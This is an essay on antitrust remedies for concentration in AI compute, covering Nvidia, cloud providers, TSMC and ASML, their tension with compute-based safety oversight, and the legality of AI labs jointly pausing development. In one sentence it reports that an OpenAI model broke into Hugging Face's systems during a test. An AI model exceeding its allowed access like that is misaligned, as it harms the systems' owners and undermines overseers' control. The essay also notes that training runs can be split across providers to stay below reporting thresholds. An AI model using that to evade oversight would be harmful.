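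In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the information they needed to connect their servers to Windows. It fined the company €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documentation and €899 million in 2008 for charging too much for access, though a court later cut the second fine to €860 million. Nvidia could likewise undermine a similar order by publishing late, changing interfaces often, or moving its best work into libraries the order doesn't cover. Independent engineers could check compliance by trying to run a fixed set of programs on another chip using only the published documents. Even full compliance would not make those programs run fast on the other chip, since much of CUDA's value comes from years of tuning to Nvidia's hardware.

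Separation would require Nvidia to sell a business, most obviously the networking division it built from Mellanox. An independent networking company would gain from serving AMD's customers and would have no reason to favour Nvidia's chips. The two companies could recreate the old arrangement through a long exclusive contract, but that would be easier to detect than a pattern of slow deliveries. Separation would make engineering harder, because Nvidia designs its processors and the links between them together so that dozens of chips in a rack can work as one. It would not change Nvidia's share of the accelerator market.

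American courts would also resist separation. In 2001 an appeals court threw out an order splitting Microsoft in two and asked for a clearer causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. If the Justice Department proves tying, a ban on the practice, backed by delivery data, is the better first remedy. Removing the translation clause would be an easy addition if the evidence covers CUDA. Separation makes sense only if the ban fails. For neoclouds, an order could guarantee that any company Nvidia finances may buy any chips it chooses.

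### Cloud lock-in and rules set in advance

Cloud customers can be locked in even when they have several suppliers. Providers have traditionally charged little or nothing to bring data in and a fee per gigabyte to take it out. Customers also build their systems around one provider's databases and management tools, which rarely have an exact equivalent elsewhere. Software licences add another barrier, since a company that relies on Microsoft's server software may pay more to run it on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Microsoft's.

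For a one-time move, transfer fees matter less to AI developers than to ordinary businesses. At an illustrative $0.05 per gigabyte, removing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000, which is trivial compared with the rent for a large cluster of accelerators. But a developer that keeps its data with one provider and rents chips from another might move that much every day, which would cost about $18 million a year. Such fees discourage companies from shopping around for accelerators while keeping everything else with their current provider.

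Britain's CMA finished a market investigation into cloud services in July 2025. In this type of inquiry, the CMA can find that a market works badly without proving that anyone broke the law. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year, and that transfer fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's licensing all harmed competition. The CMA ordered no immediate changes, but its inquiry group recommended that it consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a designation under a newer law that would let the CMA write rules for each company.

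The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers the right to switch cloud providers with at most two months' notice and normally requires the old provider to complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for data transfer. They may still pass on their costs when a customer uses two clouds side by side, so the law does less to limit charges for the daily transfers that could matter more to AI developers.

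The Digital Markets Act imposes stricter duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between businesses and their customers. Its automatic thresholds are based on user numbers, which suits social networks and app stores better than data centres. No cloud service had met them when the Commission opened inquiries in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should qualify anyway. The Commission aimed to finish within about 12 months. In a third inquiry, it is asking whether the act's duties suit cloud services.

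Rules like these apply from a known date to every firm in a defined group, whereas in an abuse case the authority must prove one firm's past conduct and its effects. That can take decades. AMD complained about Intel's rebates to computer makers in 2000, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and in 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that most of the case had failed. AI hardware would have gone through many generations in that time. Advance rules are quicker to enforce but more likely to target the wrong practices, because officials must guess which ones will matter. They can be fairly confident about transfer fees, which clearly discourage customers from leaving. Chip allocation varies from customer to customer, so a case built on evidence suits it better.

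### Splitting a cloud company

Belfield's example of a cloud break-up is a good test of the claim that concentration in compute is easy to remedy. Splitting a firm with share *s* into two equal firms halves its contribution to the HHI, from *s*² to 2 × (*s*/2)². Belfield and Hua's Verfassungsblog article puts Amazon's market share at 32%, so splitting Amazon this way would cut its contribution from 1,024 to 512, and the index for the three largest providers from 1,529 to 1,017.

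In a standard economic model where firms choose how much to sell, the average profit margin, as a share of price, equals the index divided by the product of 10,000 and the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a drop of 512 points in the index would cut the average margin by about 2.6 percentage points, a modest gain for customers.

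Even this gain depends on the two new companies being able to expand. When accelerators are scarce, each company already rents out every chip it has, so demand and the fixed supply set the price. The split would not increase that supply or change concentration in accelerators, memory, packaging or lithography. It could also weaken buyers' bargaining position with Nvidia, because each company would place orders half as large and only one could inherit Amazon's chip design team. The other would have to rely more on Nvidia than before, or on a supply contract with the company that kept the team.

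Dividing the data centres would also be difficult. Cloud companies group them into regions, each of which costs about $10 billion to set up according to Belfield, and customers keep copies of their systems in several centres within a region in case one fails. If a court gave each successor whole regions, a customer who needed a data centre in Ireland would still have only one successor to choose from. If it split every region, both successors would have fewer backup sites. Both would also need the control software and enough of the engineers who understand it, and those engineers could resign.

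The legal basis for forcing a sale is also weak. A 32% share is just below the level that Learned Hand said in 1945 was too low for a monopoly, and below the Commission's usual minimum for dominance. Britain is an exception because the CMA can order a sale after a market investigation without finding any abuse. Its predecessor used this power to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted, but the CMA did not use it for cloud services.

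Belfield and Hua are right that hardware is easier to count and transfer than data or staff. However, hardware is easiest to divide in the cloud market, where dominance is hardest to prove. Nvidia is the most clearly dominant supplier, but it owns no chip factories that a court could transfer to a rival. Its power rests on its designs, its software and its priority access to TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

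### TSMC, ASML and the reach of antitrust

No authority has shown that TSMC or ASML abused its position. In 2017, GlobalFoundries, a smaller chipmaker, complained to the European Commission about TSMC's rebates and exclusivity terms, but no formal case followed. Neither American nor European antitrust law lets an authority restructure a company merely because it is indispensable.

Even if abuse were proven, few remedies would be useful. Belfield suggests giving competitors access to manufacturing equipment, but Samsung and Intel already own EUV machines and have still struggled to match TSMC. Much of TSMC's advantage comes from process knowledge that engineers build up over years and that raises the number of working chips on each wafer. ASML's position is even harder to copy. Belfield and Hua note that if a mirror in one of its machines were the size of Germany, its largest flaw would be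 less than a tenth of a millimetre high. A court could order ASML to license its patents, but another company and its suppliers would still have to learn how to make such a mirror.

Conduct orders could do more. If TSMC required its chipmaking customers to buy its packaging too, an authority could order it to release finished wafers to other packaging firms. If ASML favoured one chipmaker in return for exclusivity, an authority could forbid the deal. These orders would keep markets open to competitors but would not create new competitors.

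Antitrust jurisdiction can extend to these layers despite foreign control, contrary to Akimitsu's argument. American law covers foreign conduct with a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce, and the EU's highest court accepted a similar test in the Intel case in 2017. American prosecutors have used this power against AU Optronics, a Taiwanese component maker. In 2012 a court fined the company $500 million for fixing the price of display panels, and some of its executives went to prison.

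But an American appeals court later barred most of Motorola's damages claim over the same cartel, because Motorola's foreign subsidiaries had bought the panels abroad. A case over chips sold in Taiwan could meet the same objection, at least if a private company brought it. Courts are also reluctant to apply antitrust law when a foreign government has required the conduct. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters on that ground, which supports Akimitsu on gallium, where Beijing controls exports.

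An American or European authority could probably forbid harmful conduct by TSMC and ASML and collect fines from them, since both companies have assets and large customers within its reach. But an American judge would need Taiwan's help to break up factories there.

### Subsidies for new entrants

Antitrust orders cannot create a second TSMC, so governments have tried to create one with subsidies. European state-aid rules limit these subsidies to the funding gap, the amount by which a project's costs exceed its expected earnings in present value. If a factory costs €10 billion and its owner expects to earn back €6 billion, the government may contribute up to €4 billion. Under the European Chips Act, which took effect in 2023, the plant must also be the first of its kind in Europe. Without such limits, richer countries could outbid poorer ones for factories that companies would have built anyway.

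EU state aid rules do not ensure that subsidies increase competition. In August 2024 the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a chip factory in Dresden that is 70% owned by TSMC. The plant will make older types of chips for cars and industry, not AI accelerators. It should make European supply more secure, but the aid went to the firm that already leads the market.

Japan has committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022 that is developing advanced chips with technology from IBM. The plan addresses the know-how problem because IBM agreed to teach Rapidus the process, which a court could not have forced it to do. Rapidus has shown working prototype transistors, but it still has to manufacture in volume at a competitive cost, and it will buy its EUV machines from ASML like everyone else. Subsidy can plausibly add a competitor in fabrication within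 a decade, but adding one in lithography would probably take longer.

### Equal treatment, separation and public compute

Other writers would regulate compute more like a railway or an electricity grid. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), propose equal-treatment duties for companies that control AI's infrastructure, separation between layers of the industry, and a public alternative to private cloud services. Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West also favour separating the layers in *Computational Power and AI* (2023).

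A duty of equal treatment would require Google, for example, to offer TPUs to outside developers on the same terms as its own model team. But the team pays only an internal price, which Google can set at any level. If Google doubled the price for both, the team's payments would stay within the company, while a rival would bear the full increase. The duty would therefore have to cover quantities and waiting times as well as prices. During a shortage, a rule that fills the same fraction of every order would encourage customers to order more than they need. If customers expect to receive 60% of what they request, a company that needs 600 chips will ask for 1,000.

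Separating cloud services from AI development would remove the motive for favouritism, because a cloud company with no models of its own would only lose a customer by turning a developer away. Unlike Belfield's break-up, this separation would leave the number of cloud companies and the index unchanged, but it would address foreclosure, which is the more specific worry for AI developers. The drawbacks could be serious, since Google designs its chips and models together and cloud companies have financed much of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Authorities would also have to decide whether a minority stake counts as common ownership.

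Public compute would add capacity outside the hyperscalers. The European Union plans several "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which could help universities and small companies that cannot afford commercial clusters. But if the operators fill them with Nvidia's accelerators, the gigafactories will reduce dependence on the cloud companies while increasing Nvidia's sales. A government that wanted to reduce dependence on Nvidia as well could reserve part of each order for other chip designs and pay to adapt the software. That would give AMD or a start-up a large, dependable customer without anyone having to prove an abuse of dominance.

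## How antitrust remedies affect safety rules that work through compute

Public clusters, cloud break-ups and subsidies for new chipmakers would all put AI hardware into more hands. That could be a problem for compute governance, which means overseeing AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. Its supporters value the bottlenecks that competition authorities want to open up. Belfield has argued for both antitrust remedies and compute governance. He and 18 others co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which sets out the case for governing AI through its hardware.

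### Why compute can be governed

The case for safety rules that work through compute rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields and needs large amounts of power and cooling. One estimate found only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, and it is supplied by few firms.

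The small number of suppliers strengthens the other three properties. An official tracing advanced chips can start with TSMC's customers instead of searching worldwide. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute might become harder to govern if the supply chain changes.

Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers, which run the hardware, monitor its use. The providers would also protect models from theft, keep records of how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work under anti-money-laundering laws.

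A cloud provider can estimate how much compute a customer's training run used from billing and basic monitoring data, without access to the customer's code. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed achieved, times the duration. For example, 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can't tell from these records which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a safety test.

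A 2023 US executive order would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Testing the conflict remedy by remedy

The argument against antitrust remedies is that they create more suppliers, which weakens oversight through compute because that oversight relies on there being few. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* makes a related point about defence, warning that break-ups and interoperability mandates may have unintended consequences.

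Inspectors need only one step in the supply chain to have few suppliers. Later steps can have many companies, as long as someone records what passes through them. Most antitrust remedies don't add suppliers at the steps that have the fewest.

The argument that antitrust remedies weaken safety rules that work through compute applies best to a cloud break-up, because cloud companies would keep the records. Splitting Amazon would add only a small burden for regulators, who would have one more company to supervise, but it would also give a customer refused by other providers one more to try. Suppose each provider independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a prohibited customer. The chance that at least one accepts a customer who tries them all is about 14% with three providers (1 − 0.95³), 19% with four, and 40% with ten.

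These figures apply if providers decide independently. A shared list of refused customers would lower them, but competitors who agree on whom to refuse may be organising an illegal boycott, so a regulator should keep the list. The regulator should also add up each customer's usage across providers. If a developer split the training run described above equally among four providers, each would see only about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the European threshold.

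Separating cloud services from AI development might even improve oversight. Heim and colleagues worry that a company training models in its own data centres could escape the rules by classing the work as internal use. An independent cloud company would have no reason to do this, because it has no model team of its own to protect.

A new designer of AI accelerators would usually still depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so officials could count its chips where TSMC makes them. Groq's first processor was an exception because GlobalFoundries made it with an older process that needs no EUV lithography, so officials watching only TSMC and ASML would have missed it. This gap matters more for running the largest models, which was the purpose of Groq's chip, than for training them. A subsidised factory such as Rapidus's would make TSMC less useful as a checkpoint, but ASML would remain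 one.

Opening CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, adds no supplier at any step, but it could still weaken a safety rule. If Nvidia agreed to build chips that report their location, customers who disliked this could switch more easily to another company's chips that lacked the feature. A ban on tying carries a similar risk. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on the connections between chips as one way to cap computing power. If such a limit were built into Nvidia's networking equipment, customers could avoid it by buying another company's equipment.

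A legal standard for every accelerator and network switch above a certain performance level would close both gaps. It would take longer to introduce than a private understanding with Nvidia, and that delay is the main drawback of having more suppliers. But an understanding with one company leaves its competitors free to sell chips without the feature.

### Racing and concentrated power

More competition could also be dangerous because it speeds up AI development. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can gain time by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Cheaper compute could bring more developers to the frontier and shorten the lead that a careful developer might otherwise use for testing.

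Antitrust remedies may do little to speed up AI development or shrink the leads of top developers. As long as TSMC's capacity limits chip supply, a remedy against Nvidia would change who gets chips more than how many are made. Leads are also shrinking for other reasons. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6, partly because of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Monopoly prices are also a poor way to slow development, because the richest labs can pay them while university groups that study safety often cannot.

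The reply to the racing objection is that concentrated compute is itself dangerous. A company that controlled most of it could decide which developers survive, and a government could seize control of AI by taking over that one company. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, so they don't treat more concentrated control of compute as purely beneficial. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

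The racing objection has some merit when applied to subsidies and public clusters, because they would add capacity. It is a weak objection to banning tying or blocking a merger, the remedies authorities are closest to using.

### How safety rules affect competition

Safety rules can entrench the large companies they regulate, because compliance has fixed costs. If testing and reporting cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it and one with $100 million spends 10%. Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Heim and colleagues likewise expect their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it targets workloads costing tens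 of millions of dollars or more.

Companies above a threshold would still face the full wait for approval. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, compared a proposed testing agency to the DMV, the US driver-licensing offices known for long queues. Sacks argued that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese companies would not face that constraint. A wait would hurt a growing company with a single product more than one with other income.

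Cloud providers that enforce safety rules would sometimes have to refuse customers. American law generally lets a company choose its customers. In Europe, a dominant supplier that refuses to provide an indispensable input needs an objective justification, and safety can be hard to use as one. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, told the European Commission that it had blocked rivals' nails because they were dangerous. An EU court rejected this defence in 1991, noting that Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that it was not a dominant company's role to remove such products on its own initiative.

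The same reasoning could apply to Google if it refused TPUs to a competing developer on safety grounds. A refusal would be easier to defend if the provider had published its criteria, applied them to its own model team and let an outside body review the decision. If a statute required the refusal, the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance. They depend on bottlenecks, since Washington and its allies can effectively restrict exports of chipmaking machines only because so few companies make them. The controls have also kept Nvidia's best chips out of China and given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give their targets a reason to build a separate supply chain. In the long run, such a supply chain could weaken the bottleneck more than any antitrust order.

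Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To tell whether it needs a licence, a data-centre operator must know who its customers are and how much computing power they use, so the rule gives cloud companies part of the role that Heim and colleagues proposed. Small foreign cloud companies may lack the compliance departments that hyperscalers already have for this.

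Export controls can also apply to finished models. Just Security notes that the US government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. Such controls can quickly drive customers to competitors, whether or not they improve security.

### Shared hardware-security standards

Chipmakers might agree among themselves on common security features, as in the example from Belfield and Hua's Verfassungsblog article. Such an agreement could shut out new entrants, depending on its terms.

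Under the European Commission's guidelines, a technical standard is normally lawful if any interested company can help set it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and everyone can license the necessary technology on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that requires a chip to prove its location to within a certain distance, but leaves the method open, lets a start-up comply in its own way. If the standard instead prescribes a circuit that Nvidia has patented, and cloud companies agree to buy only certified chips, it shuts out any chipmaker that cannot get a licence.

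Companies can easily use safety as a pretext for excluding competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of these manufacturers in 1988.

One of the European conditions, that adoption be voluntary, is poorly suited to a safety feature, because customers who want to avoid oversight will buy chips without it. An open standards body could write the technical specification, but a government would have to make it compulsory.

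### What AI developers may agree on

Hua and Belfield's earlier article, *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), examined cooperation between developers, mainly under EU law. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is the fullest treatment of such cooperation under American law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Felstead thinks that joint safety testing, sharing incident reports and building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems, provided the companies keep prices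 and launch plans out of these projects. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

A joint pause in development is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead works through four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for pausing when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself under public pressure. This is lawful, since there is no agreement.
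- Developers sign a contract to pause together, which a court could find illegal per se.
- Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not break antitrust law.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement, which a plaintiff would need to prove. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

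Joint safety work already has some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably doesn't cover pauses. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it expects to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

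Fear of antitrust liability still seems to affect what companies do. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, testified that members had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security. Rivalry may be part of the reason, but a company also loses little by following a lawyer's advice to say nothing, even though its silence harms everyone else.

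### Proposals and the 2026 calls for a slower pace

The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They later opened an inquiry into replacing them, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in any new guidelines. Such guidance would reassure some companies, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or states.

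The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or assistance about serious AI risks, or agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce them. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address these risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and it could seek an injunction if the plan was likely to increase the risks overall. Representative Bob Latta has offered a similar exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

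The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Just Security article, whose authors helped develop the proposal, is too confident in arguing that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The bill rules out price-fixing and boycotts under the exemption for sharing information but has no matching clause for joint delays. It also sets no waiting period after a company gives notice, and it keeps the notices from the public. This secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check what companies do under the bill, as secret terms did with China's Mellanox conditions.

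The exemption is also broad enough to matter for compute, because it covers any organisation outside the federal government and defines assistance to include hardware. Cloud companies could plausibly use it to agree on limits to a dangerous training run, although the ban on boycotts would complicate a shared list of customers they refuse to serve.

That summer, employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explained that every lab might prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

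Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would not wait for one. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that both remarks are now part of a lawsuit. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four paying users filed the proposed class action in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI and so made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

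The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and similar announcements are not enough by themselves. Amodei's remark about a waiver could show that the companies had not yet agreed to anything. But one chief executive publicly proposed a slowdown and competitors publicly accepted within hours, which looks more like an agreement than quiet copying would.

Calls for an antitrust exemption or antitrust guidance on AI safety had produced neither by mid-November 2026. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for broad protection, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The American Institute of Physics' page tracking the Senate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the bill's introduction. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's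 *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters.

### The charge of regulatory capture

"Moat-digging" is the charge that companies engage in regulatory capture by shaping rules to protect themselves from competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

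In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, Anthropic responds that its proposals put the leading companies at a disadvantage. The laws it has supported exempt smaller companies, and its preferred version of pacing would slow only the best models while others catch up.

This is a good answer to the charge that regulation keeps newcomers out, but not to the antitrust objection, because leading companies can gain from slowing down together even if nobody is excluded. They would spend less on chips and face less pressure to improve their products, and customers would be worse off. A public authority should therefore set the pace and decide when a pause ends. Companies would still share what they know about the dangers but would not negotiate with each other over how much to slow down.
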